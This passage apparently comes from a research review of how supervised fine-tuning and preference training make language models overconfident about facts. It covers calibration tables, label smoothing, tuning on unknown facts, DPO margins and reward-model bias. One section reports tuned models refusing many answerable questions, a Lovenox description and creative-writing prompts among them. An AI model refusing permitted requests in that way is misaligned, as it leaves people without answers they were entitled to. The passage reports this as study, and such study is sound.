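| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.031 → 0.388 | 0.357 | 0.021 → 0.338 | 0.317 |
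| Qwen3-8B | 0.041 → 0.268 | 0.227 | 0.034 → 0.215 | 0.181 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.038 → 0.251 | 0.213 | 0.029 → 0.198 | 0.169 |

ECE rises more on PopQA than on TriviaQA in all five pairs, as B predicts. But the difference is only 0.04 to 0.06, and the rise on TriviaQA is at least three-quarters of the rise on PopQA. On these figures, tuning makes models overconfident about facts in general and slightly more so about rarer ones.

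Even the small difference may have little to do with rarity. Overconfidence can't raise a model's ECE above its error rate. The tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 62.1% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so the limit was 0.379, and its ECE was already 0.338. On PopQA, it answered 42.8% correctly, so the limit was 0.572. Tuning could therefore have raised confidence by the same amount on both sets and still produced a bigger gap on PopQA, the harder one. PopQA also differs from TriviaQA in using questions generated from templates rather than written by people, and it includes many famous subjects.

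Sorting PopQA by page views would avoid most of these problems. Huang and colleagues did sort the errors this way and report that confident errors are most common for subjects with between 10 and 10,000 monthly views, which is a wide band. More importantly, they plot where the errors fall but don't give ECE for the base and tuned models in each band, which would need no new data. Confident errors could peak in a band simply because models make the most errors there.

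B also has indirect support. Zong and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, a tuned model, was much worse calibrated on rare PopQA facts than on common ones. If its base version was well calibrated on both, tuning must have done more damage on the rare facts. But OpenAI has not released the base version, and it may already have been poorly calibrated on rare facts. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of why base models are calibrated applies only when the questions resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining text, and questions about rare facts may not. B is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for A.

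### Separating lost recall from raised confidence

Tuning can widen the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy by making the model more confident or by making it right less often. A developer can correct excess confidence by rescaling it, but rescaling does not restore forgotten facts.

The main results for LLaMA-3.1-8B let us separate the effects of higher confidence and lower accuracy. If the tuned model is overconfident in every bin, which is consistent with Huang and colleagues' plots, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, or 45.6 + 26.2 = 71.8%. The base model had an accuracy of 55.3% and an ECE of 1.8 points, so its average confidence was between 53.5% and 57.1%. Average confidence therefore rose by about 15 to 18 points, while accuracy fell by 9.7. Together these changes widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 24 to 28 points, and lost accuracy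 accounts for 35% to 40% of that.

By the same calculation, lost accuracy explains a similar share of the wider gap for Mistral-Nemo-12B and a smaller share, between a sixth and a quarter, for the two Qwen3 models. Raised confidence explains the larger part in every pair. If the breakdown by question set is right and accuracy actually rose, raised confidence explains all of it. The exam results also suggest this, since Mistral-7B's ECE on MMLU increased by 0.211 with no change in accuracy.

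Lower accuracy also doesn't prove that a tuned model lost knowledge. In the main comparison, the base models had two worked examples to copy, and the tuned models may have had none. A tuned model may also decline to answer, and a program that looks for the right name will count that as an error. The annotators read only confident errors, so their audit cannot show in how many of the other errors the model declined to answer.

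Models give some wrong answers despite having stored at least part of the right answer. Huang and colleagues checked how highly a model ranked the first token of the correct answer when it made a confident error. On TriviaQA, the median rank was 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen3-8B, out of tens of thousands of possible tokens. On PopQA, it was 42 and 16. Errors on TriviaQA, which has more familiar facts, were therefore often near misses, while errors on the more obscure PopQA more often came from a model that had stored little of the fact. Tuning did not appear to change this much in Mistral-7B, where the correct first token ranked first in 3.8% of the tuned model's confident errors and 4.1% of the base model's.

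*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) gives a larger role to knowledge that a model has but does not use. In tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, between 16% and 47% of wrong answers occurred when the correct concept already had substantial probability, and the share increased with model size. In these failures, that probability was spread over several wordings of the concept, whereas in correct answers it was concentrated on one. A wrong name with a single obvious wording can then be more probable than any one wording of the right name.

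### When the right answer stops appearing

Khalil and Mourad's *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) provides stronger evidence that tuning can damage recall itself. It describes their entry in LM-KBC 2026, a contest in which a language model had to list every correct object for a subject and a relation, such as the countries that border a given country or the city where a person died. Contestants could not look anything up or fine-tune the model. Some questions had no correct answer, and a system scored a full point on those by returning nothing.

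Khalil and Mourad's base-model system completed sentences instead of answering questions. It gave gemma-3-27b several finished sentences, such as one stating the area of Lake Victoria, and then an unfinished one about the lake in question. It drew 64 to 256 completions and kept the answers that recurred. This system scored 0.684 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best system they could build around the tuned version, which had worked examples and an extra step for checking each answer, scored 0.568.

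Those two systems differ in more than the model, so the 0.116 difference between them overstates the effect of tuning. Khalil and Mourad also ran the base-model system on four pairs of models, changing only the weights. In a smaller test, they asked each model for the areas of 100 places and sampled 8 to 12 answers for each wording of the question. They recorded how often the most common answer was right and how often the right answer appeared at all.

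| Pair | Loss in contest score from tuned weights | Most common answer right, base → tuned (chat) | Right answer ever appeared, base → tuned (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 0.085 | 88% → 59% | 95% → 69% |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.085 | 72% → 37% | 84% → 47% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.016 | 71% → 63% | 90% → 87% |
| gemma-2-27b | 0.000 | 72% → 64% | 82% → 77% |

The two tuned Gemma 3 models did slightly worse still, at 58% and 32%, when they received the same unfinished sentences as the base models, so the chat format did not cause their drop. Khalil and Mourad chose the best wording for each model using the same 100 questions they scored it on. This makes all the percentages a little too high, but it could hardly produce a drop of 30 or 40 points.

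They conclude that the tuned gemma-3-27b forgot facts it had learned, but the disappearance of right answers from the samples is not enough to establish that. An answer with a probability of 10% has about a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples, while one with a probability of 1% has only about a 10% chance. If tuning merely concentrated probability on the most likely answer, the others would become too rare to show up in a few samples, even if they were still more likely than most alternatives. Badhe and colleagues point out that many systems also discard the least likely words before sampling, so a right answer that has become unlikely enough can never appear.

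The fall in the most common answer's accuracy is more informative, because extra confidence alone should not cause it. Making a model more confident in its most common answer doesn't change which answer that is. In the Gemma 3 models, the most common answer did change, often from a right one to a wrong one. Whether the original fact is lost or only harder to retrieve, a user who asks for it will usually get a different answer.

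Gemma 2 and Mistral-Nemo show that tuning does not inevitably cause this loss. It seems to depend on how a developer tunes a particular model, including the data and the length of training. In the main results from Huang and colleagues, Mistral-Nemo's accuracy fell by 10.1 points. When Khalil and Mourad kept the prompt the same, it lost only 0.016 in the contest and 5 points on the areas. The two studies used different questions, but the contrast suggests that much of the 10-point fall came from the prompts and that the model lost little knowledge.

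Khalil and Mourad did not measure confidence or sort the subjects by popularity, but people write about some of the contest's relations far more than others. Any atlas shows which countries share a border, and the tuned gemma-3-27b system scored 0.946 on this relation, close to the base model's 0.958. It scored 0.617 on areas, against the base model's 0.820, and 0.160 on the seating capacity of venues, against 0.316. We would expect this pattern if tuning mainly impaired recall of facts that rarely appear in the training data. But areas and capacities are also numbers, which a model must give to within 5%, and tuning may just make it worse at producing exact figures. Comparing scores on the areas of famous and obscure lakes would help distinguish the two explanations.

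## How supervised fine-tuning makes models too sure

Tülu 3's developers released a checkpoint after each training stage, which makes it possible to estimate roughly how much of the model's overconfidence comes from supervised fine-tuning and how much from the preference training that follows. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang et al.) reports 63 confident errors in the base model, 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after a last round of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning thus accounts for about a quarter of the increase in this model.

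Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is that training on a single reference answer pushes the model's probabilities towards 1. The other is that reference answers contain facts the model never learned, so imitating those answers teaches it to state things it has no basis for.

### Training on a single reference answer

Suppose a model gives the first piece of the reference answer a probability of 0.6. The loss on that piece is −log 0.6, or 0.51. The loss falls to 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and to 0.01 at 0.99. Each training step raises the score of the reference piece in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. This increase shrinks as p grows, but reaches zero only when p is 1.

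Pretraining uses the same loss without making models overconfident, because a base model sees many similar passages that continue in different ways. If a word follows a certain kind of phrase 70% of the time, the average loss is 0.61 when the model gives that word a probability of 0.7, and 1.39 when it gives 0.99. But an instruction dataset usually pairs each request with one answer, and developers often train on the dataset several times. Once the model has learned which answer belongs to which request, the loss no longer penalises a probability near 1. The model reaches this point sooner when the dataset is small and uniform in style.

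That explains high confidence on the tuning examples, but the errors occur on other questions. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that imitating text keeps a model calibrated, which should in principle also apply to supervised fine-tuning, at least for questions like those in the tuning data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports this with a Qwen3-4B model trained on labelled tasks that included trivia and school mathematics. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was well calibrated on such tasks.

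The problem should therefore appear when questions differ from the tuning data. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) explain this using a mathematical upper limit on a model's calibration error on unfamiliar data. The limit rises as the model's internal features become more alike, which earlier research had found happens during fine-tuning. But a higher limit allows a larger error without showing that one occurs, so their experiments are better evidence than the theory.

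### What counts as heavy tuning

Badhe and colleagues blame "a large amount" of instruction tuning, which could mean more examples, more passes through the same examples or larger changes to the model's weights. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) separated some of these in an early study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on two datasets, cut to the same size. GPT-3 had generated one, Alpaca, from 175 seed tasks, and thousands of volunteers had written the conversations in the other, OpenAssistant. The researchers measured calibration on ordinary text, on the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and on MMLU.

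In almost every run, calibration got worse with more passes through the data. Alpaca worsened it more than OpenAssistant did. After one pass through OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but further passes quickly reversed this. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca had a worse effect because its examples are so alike, and a plot of the answers by meaning shows Alpaca's in tighter clusters. But they did not vary diversity on its own, and the datasets also differ in whether people or a model wrote the answers.

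Heavy tuning in this sense does not mean tuning on a large dataset. Huang, Lu and Zeng found that LLaMA3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU of 0.113 after tuning on Alpaca and 0.050 after tuning on the far larger Tülu 3 mixture. Mistral-7B's error was also higher after Alpaca (0.134) than after Tülu 3 (0.096), while Gemma2-2B was about equally poorly calibrated after both.

Zhu and colleagues also compared ordinary fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, which has almost 17 million numbers, the correction might be the product of two thin matrices with 65,536 numbers in total. Models trained with LoRA were better calibrated on all three tests, and extra passes often changed their ECE by only about 0.001.

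Later results with RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, show that this advantage is not general. In *HypeLoRA* (2026), LoRA gave better calibration than full fine-tuning on two language-understanding tasks and worse calibration on two others. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a larger difference on a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning gave an average confidence of 0.96 and an ECE of 0.018, while LoRA gave an average confidence between 0.76 and 0.80 and an ECE of about 0.15.

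A very confident model can be well calibrated if it is also nearly always right, as it may be on the task it has just trained on. LoRA probably helped LLaMA because it preserved the base model's calibration. RoBERTa had to learn its classification tasks from scratch, so it had no calibration on them to preserve.

### Label smoothing

If training on a single answer makes models too confident, softening the target should help. Label smoothing does this by taking a small share β of the probability away from the reference piece and spreading it evenly over all K possible pieces:

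target for piece k = (1 − β) · δₖ + β/K,

where δₖ is 1 for the reference piece and 0 for any other. With four possible pieces and β = 0.1, the target is 0.925 for the reference piece and 0.025 for each of the others. The loss is now lowest when the model's probabilities match these numbers.

| Probability of the reference piece | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.357 | 0.503 |
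| 0.925 | 0.078 | 0.349 |
| 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.521 |

The other three pieces share the remaining probability equally. Moving from 0.925 to 0.997 lowers the ordinary loss, but it raises the smoothed loss slightly more than dropping to 0.7 would. Real vocabularies are much larger. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 pieces, which puts the target just above 0.90. A model that kept its probabilities at or below this target on new questions would never reach the 0.95 threshold for a confident error.

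Huang, Lu and Zeng tuned three models on three datasets, with and without smoothing, and tested each on three multiple-choice sets. Smoothing lowered ECE in all 27 comparisons, although two comparisons have identical figures for different models, probably through a copying error. On MMLU after tuning on the Tülu 3 mixture, ECE fell from 0.096 to 0.028 for Mistral-7B, from 0.050 to 0.012 for LLaMA3-8B and from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma2-2B. Accuracy changed by half a point or less in these three cases.

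The gain from smoothing was much smaller for LLaMA3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue that a small model with a large vocabulary cannot concentrate its probability enough to become very overconfident, so there is little for smoothing to correct.

Smoothing does not change the facts in the tuning data, so its success supports the first explanation, that hard targets inflate confidence. The support is limited, because lowering confidence would help any overconfident model, whatever the cause. Like rescaling, smoothing cannot restore a fact the model has lost, and it does not make a model answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact.

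### Languages missing from the tuning data

The same group then asked whether the added confidence spreads to material the tuning data does not cover. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used two translated versions of MMLU, one in 29 languages and the other, GlobalMMLU, in 42, with the same questions in every language. These are averages over the 42 languages for models tuned on OpenHermes, another instruction dataset.

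| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 32.6% → 37.2% | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4% → 37.2% | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% → 43.9% | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

After tuning, the model became more confident on questions in Yoruba, a West African language that does not appear in the tuning data, but its accuracy stayed the same. The added confidence must have spread from the languages it was tuned on. Smoothing reduced the overconfidence in Yoruba too, without any Yoruba examples.

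Tuning does not worsen calibration for every combination of model and test, although Huang, Lu and colleagues report that it does so in every language. On the 29-language test, which has up to ten options per question, Mistral-7B's average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.150 to 0.132 after tuning on OpenHermes.

The Yoruba result shows that tuning can raise confidence where the model lacks knowledge, but it does not show how much tuning does this for rare facts in a familiar language. The two cases are similar because the model has seen little text in Yoruba and little text about any rare fact. If tuning raises confidence everywhere but raises accuracy only where the model already has the knowledge, the gap between confidence and accuracy will widen most where the model knows least, and claim B will be true. But a question in Yoruba may ask about a very common fact, and the model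 may fail because it cannot read the question well. When a question about an obscure film director is in ordinary English, the model may still recognise the name as unfamiliar and lower its confidence.

### Answers the model has no basis for

The second explanation is that the reference answers can include facts the base model never learned. Suppose a tuning example asks for a short biography of a little-known archer, and the answer gives her birthplace and her medals. A model that doesn't know these facts can lower the loss only by memorising them or by getting better at producing plausible details. If many examples are like this, the model may learn to supply details whether or not it knows them.

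In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test. They asked a model each question several times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They called a fact "highly known" if the model always answered correctly and "unknown" if it never did, with two grades in between. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its mistakes on facts it had known before rose roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm.

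Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had reliably known before fine-tuning. Accuracy reached 93% within two passes, while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set held only known facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%. Models learn unknown facts last, which is another reason why extra passes do harm.

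Kaplan and colleagues doubt, however, that the model had learned to guess. They taught it which countries invented places belonged to, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If training on unknown answers teaches a habit of guessing, both kinds should reduce accuracy on real places equally. But with a million invented places, that accuracy fell by 39 points for realistic names and by no more than 4 for codes. With 10,000 places, the loss grew steadily as the names became more realistic, from 2.1 points for codes to 10.3 for fully realistic names.

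Their explanation is interference. The model stores facts about similar names in overlapping ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer about Milan towards Greece. In their mathematical model, the chance of forgetting an old fact depends on

m / (η √(S/d)),

where m is the right answer's lead over its closest rival before tuning, η is the learning rate, S is the total squared overlap between the new subjects and the old one, and d is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation. The smaller this ratio, the more likely the model is to forget. A rare fact probably has a small lead, so the formula suggests that tuning would erase rare facts first. Kaplan and colleagues did not test this, because they used only facts that the model knew well.

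The remedies they tried fit this account. One was self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the probabilities it gave earlier in training. It cut the loss from about 15 points to 2 while the model still learned the new facts. Another was to update only the attention layers, which pass information between words. The model then learned the format but almost none of the new facts, and it forgot little.

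The effect was smaller with real instruction data. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% in the base model to 79.5%, whereas it rose to 85.2% with self-distillation.

These experiments show that new facts can damage recall of old ones, but they are a poor test of whether tuning teaches guessing. Kaplan and colleagues count an error only when a model gets a question wrong that it had previously answered correctly. A model that guesses whenever it does not know the answer would still get those questions right. Detecting guessing requires asking about things the model never knew and seeing whether it answers anyway.

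### Matching the answers to what the model knows

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test, using Qwen3-4B-Base and 3,468 opening exchanges from OpenAssistant. GPT-5 mini split each reference answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The base model answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of its five questions got an answer supporting it and no more than two got an answer contradicting it. GPT-5 mini then rewrote each reference answer without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

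The method removed 20.6% of the factual claims, including true ones. For example, one reference answer correctly said dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten times, the base model instead gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy together, so the rewritten answer left out the 85% figure.

In the most informative experiment, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in the answers. Each training set used the same prompts and contained 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. They then asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects, and checked the claims against Wikipedia or Google results.

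| Known share of factual claims in tuning answers | Refusals, biographies | Claims supported, biographies | Refusals, other subjects | Claims supported, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, yet the one tuned only on known claims refused 214 biographies and the one tuned only on unknown claims refused 4. A model probably learns from refusals to decline when it lacks the facts only if its other training examples do not show it answering without them. Interference between similar names does not explain the difference, and answer length, which ranged from 16.5 claims on average to 12.6, could hardly account for a fiftyfold gap. Tuning on half unknown claims did nearly as much harm as tuning on all unknown claims, so a developer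 would have to remove most of the unknown claims to see much benefit.

This is good evidence for the second explanation, though only from one model and one small dataset. Becker and colleagues did not measure calibration, so their result shows only what a model will state. A model could state false details even while assigning them low probability. Label smoothing would correct the probabilities if they were too high, but it would not stop the model from stating the details.

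### The cost in false refusals

The full method raised the share of supported claims in biographies to 56.2%, from 36.0% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations. Refusals rose from 4 to 252 out of 500, and the total number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561.

Much of the improvement comes from the new model skipping the hardest people. On the 248 people whom both models wrote about, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, while the new one averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The true share rose from about 49% to 56%, which accounts for roughly 8 points of the 20-point improvement.

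The new model was usually right to refuse to write a biography. In 224 of the 252 cases, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. The ordinary model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision, and 21 of its 22 claims were false. Only one refusal, about the Brazilian president Lula da Silva, replaced a mostly correct biography. Refusals were more often mistaken for the other subjects, which are generally less obscure. The new model refused to describe Lovenox, a common blood thinner, although all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about it were correct.

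Becker and colleagues also used three question sets in which half the questions have no answer because they rest on a false premise or mention something invented. Readers can calculate each model's refusal rate from the published scores.

| Questions | Unanswerable ones refused, ordinary → new | Answerable ones refused, ordinary → new |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
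| Real questions with some nouns replaced | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

The new model refused more of the questions it should refuse, but its false refusals roughly doubled on every set. On the third set, it refused almost half of the answerable questions.

Some of these false refusals may come from faults in the rewriting. One OpenAssistant user wrote that all pizzas are food, that they had eaten no food that day, and asked whether they had eaten any pizzas. The reference answer was "no", which is correct. GPT-5 mini removed no claims from it but replaced it with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information." Of the 302 refusals GPT-5 mini put into the training data, 114 replaced answers from which it had removed at most a quarter of the factual claims, and more than half of those answers contained code. The tuned model later refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test,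 most of them requests for creative writing.

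## How preference training and grading favour confident answers

DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning added about three-quarters of the confident errors that Tülu 3 gained over its base model. These stages compare or score whole answers instead of giving the model text to imitate. Researchers have traced the extra confidence to the DPO loss, to reward models that give higher scores to answers stating high confidence, and to grading that gives "I don't know" the same score of zero as a wrong answer.

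### A margin with no upper limit

Suppose judges prefer answer a₁ to answer a₂ for a request x. DPO tracks how far training has moved the two answers apart:

Δ = log[π(a₁|x)/π₀(a₁|x)] − log[π(a₂|x)/π₀(a₂|x)],

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before DPO. This preference margin starts at zero and grows when a₁ becomes more likely or a₂ less likely. The loss on the pair, and its slope, are

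loss = −log σ(βΔ) and d(loss)/dΔ = −β σ(−βΔ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β, often 0.1, controls how closely the model stays to π₀. The slope is negative at every finite Δ, so a wider margin always lowers the loss.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues blame this missing limit for overconfidence about unfamiliar facts. If the starting model gives two names about the same probability, DPO can keep widening the gap between them indefinitely. The researchers expect this gap to appear in the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for each possible next piece of text. With only two candidates, a logit gap of 0.3 gives the leader a probability of 57%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%.

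The logit margin widened at each stage of Tülu 3's training. At the first piece of the answer, it averaged 1.26 in the base model, 1.47 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.78 after DPO and 2.02 after the last round of reinforcement learning. The last round widened the margin almost as much as DPO did, even though it did not use the DPO loss.

The slope never reaches zero, but it shrinks fast, from −0.5β at the start to −0.018β when βΔ reaches 4 and −0.0003β when βΔ reaches 8. A short run will therefore leave most margins modest, and the argument matters in practice only if training goes on long enough. Whether the loss keeps falling as the margin widens also depends on the data. It does when each pair has a single verdict. If 70% of judges preferred a₁ and the dataset included all their votes, the average loss would instead be lowest at βΔ = 0.85, and a wider margin would raise it.

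A large preference margin also doesn't guarantee a large logit margin. Δ compares whole answers, so a large value may be spread over hundreds of tokens or come entirely from making a₂ less likely. A wide margin on the training pairs also doesn't guarantee one on a trivia question that the model never saw in training, and only an experiment can show whether the confidence carries over.

### Ten passes through the same preferences

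Huang and colleagues ran DPO on a tuned Mistral-7B with 3,000 preference pairs, going through them ten times, and tested the model on their 22,267 factual questions. They compared ordinary DPO with a bounded version,

loss = −log σ(min(βΔ, M)), with M = 3.8 · exp(−H / ln V),

where H is the starting model's uncertainty (entropy) about the first piece of the answer and V is the number of pieces in its vocabulary. The ceiling M is 3.8 when the starting model is certain and falls to 1.4 when it is as uncertain as possible. Once βΔ passes the ceiling, the slope is zero and the pair has no further effect.

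| Passes | Confident errors, ordinary | Confident errors, bounded | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, bounded | ECE, ordinary | ECE, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% | 0.324 | 0.291 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 0.410 | 0.363 |

The first pass of DPO added only 15 confident errors to the 1,615 the model already made. By the eighth pass, ordinary DPO had raised the count by 49%, and the bounded version made 35% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO. This fits the arithmetic of the slope, in which a small but steady effect adds up over many passes. The count also depends on β, since a lower β lets the model drift further. After one pass, the model made 1,701 confident errors with β at 0.05 and 1,595 with β at 0.2, slightly below the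 starting count.

But a developer could avoid most of the damage by stopping early. One pass of ordinary DPO gave 150 more confident errors than ten passes of the bounded version, with the same accuracy and a much lower ECE. The bound was also better at limiting confident errors than at keeping the model calibrated overall. Between the first and tenth passes, the bounded version's accuracy stayed at 47.6% while its ECE rose by 0.084, which suggests that average confidence kept rising among answers below the 0.95 threshold.

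Other results count against the logit margin as the main cause. When Huang and colleagues replaced the preference data with Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies, the average logit margin after one pass of DPO fell from 3.90 to 3.67, but the number of confident errors rose from 1,630 to 1,718. In a smaller test on 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO left 153 confident errors, a fixed ceiling left 142, and the adaptive ceilings left between 138 and 143. The adaptive ceilings, which are lower where the model is uncertain, were aimed at unfamiliar facts, but they did not clearly do better than the fixed one.

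Qwen3-8B fits this explanation least well. Its logit margin stayed near 2.2 during DPO, and the bounded version made about 3% more confident errors than the ordinary one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's high initial uncertainty, but their theorem predicts unlimited growth when the starting model is uncertain. Qwen3-8B also showed the largest proportional rise in confident errors among their five pairs of base and tuned models, so its overconfidence probably has another cause.

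### Repairs that leave the weights alone

Many developers use models that they cannot retrain, so Huang and colleagues also tested five defences that work while the model is answering. One prompt told the model to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident, and another asked it to review its first answer. A third defence withheld answers when repeated samples disagreed, and a fourth withheld answers with high entropy. The fifth adjusted the final layer's predictions by subtracting those of an earlier layer. The test set contained 4,422 answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, half of them wrong.

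Huang and colleagues required a defence to keep at least 97% of right answers, and report that none removed more than 8.3% of errors under this rule. The cautious prompt broke the rule by keeping only 65.2% of right answers. In their summary, they report this figure for LLaMA-3-8B, with just 5.6% of errors removed, which would mean the prompt removed a larger share of right answers than of errors. In their detailed results, they report the 65.2% for Qwen3-8B, with 74.8% of errors removed. The detailed version is more credible because its percentages match its counts of roughly 449 of 600 errors removed and 209 of 600 right answers lost.

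If so, Qwen3-8B could still distinguish many of its right answers from its wrong ones, even though it had given all of them a probability above 0.95. In Huang and colleagues' main results, the tuned Qwen3-8B gave 5,140 right answers and 1,768 wrong ones at this level of confidence. At the same rates, the prompt would remove about 1,320 wrong answers and 1,790 right ones. The prompt is therefore worth using only if a wrong answer does at least 1.35 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

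The same prompt barely affected Mistral-7B, removing 7.8% of its errors and keeping 97.2% of its right answers. When asked for a review, Tülu 3 after DPO withdrew 99.5% of its errors but kept only 1.9% of its right answers. A prompt can make some models more cautious, but it does not reliably limit that caution to the questions they would get wrong.

### Reward models that favour high stated confidence

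The judge chooses the preferred answer, and the DPO loss affects how strongly a model comes to favour it. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that state higher confidence. The researchers used RewardBench, a set of requests that each have a better and a worse answer, and added a prompt asking for a confidence from 0 to 10. They made two copies of the same answer, one ending with a random confidence from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3.

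Leng and colleagues looked most closely at two models, a dedicated reward model and a DPO-trained model used as a judge. Both clearly favoured high confidence scores on better and worse answers alike, whereas a reward model that tracked quality would favour low confidence on the worse ones. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse answer a high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores.

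This is direct evidence of a narrow bias. Existing preference datasets rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models were scoring an unfamiliar format. The experiment does not show that human judges prefer confident wording, or that a reward model would favour "certainly" over "probably" in an ordinary answer.

Leng and colleagues then trained language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. They say that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but ECE fell in about half of their 24 comparisons, mostly those with Llama 3. Calibration worsened more clearly when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, because the reward model's bias could then influence those scores. The results below are for Llama3-8B, answering without written reasoning. TruthfulQA's questions invite popular misconceptions.

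| Training | ECE, science | AUROC, science | ECE, TruthfulQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.093 | 0.607 | 0.461 | 0.551 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.068 | 0.651 | 0.425 | 0.544 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.096 | 0.505 | 0.548 | 0.525 |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 0.027 | 0.612 | 0.399 | 0.581 |

With the uncorrected reward model, AUROC on the science questions fell almost to 0.5, the level of chance.

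To correct the reward model, Leng and colleagues trained it further on the four combinations of better or worse answer and high or low confidence. It learned to score high confidence above low on the better answer, and low above high on the worse one. They also tried leaving the reward model alone and adjusting its scores. This method removes the stated confidence, scores the bare answer as r, and compares r with a running average of recent scores. If r is at or above the average, the model receives r + g, and if it is below, r − g, where

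g = 0.5 · |r| · (c − 0.5)

and c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer with r = 2 and c = 0.9 receives 2.4 if it beats the average and 1.6 if it does not.

Both corrections usually lowered ECE without much loss of accuracy, but they did not always make confidence better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. On common-sense questions, the corrected reward model reduced Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.173 with ordinary PPO to 0.121, but AUROC also fell, from 0.582 to 0.557. The ECE improved there because the model gave lower confidence percentages overall, which a developer could also achieve by rescaling them.

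Both corrections have a more basic problem with rare facts, because they use the judge's preference as a substitute for truth. If neither the judge nor the reward model can identify the director of an obscure film, the judge may prefer a better-written answer that names the wrong person, and the correction will then train the model to give that name confidently.

### Restoring calibration afterwards

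*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes the result of preference training as "preference collapse". Suppose 70% of people prefer one answer to another. A model that reflected this split would give the first answer 70% of their combined probability, but after preference training the model may give it nearly all. Xiao and colleagues argue that this carries over to exam questions, where the model puts almost all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right.

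Their remedy is a further round of supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the loss applied only to the answer's letter. They tested it on other questions from the same sources and on a separate science exam.

| Model | ECE, same sources: before → after | ECE after rescaling only | ECE, separate exam: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 → 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.121 → 0.069 |
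| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 → 0.038 | 0.060 | 0.085 → 0.033 |
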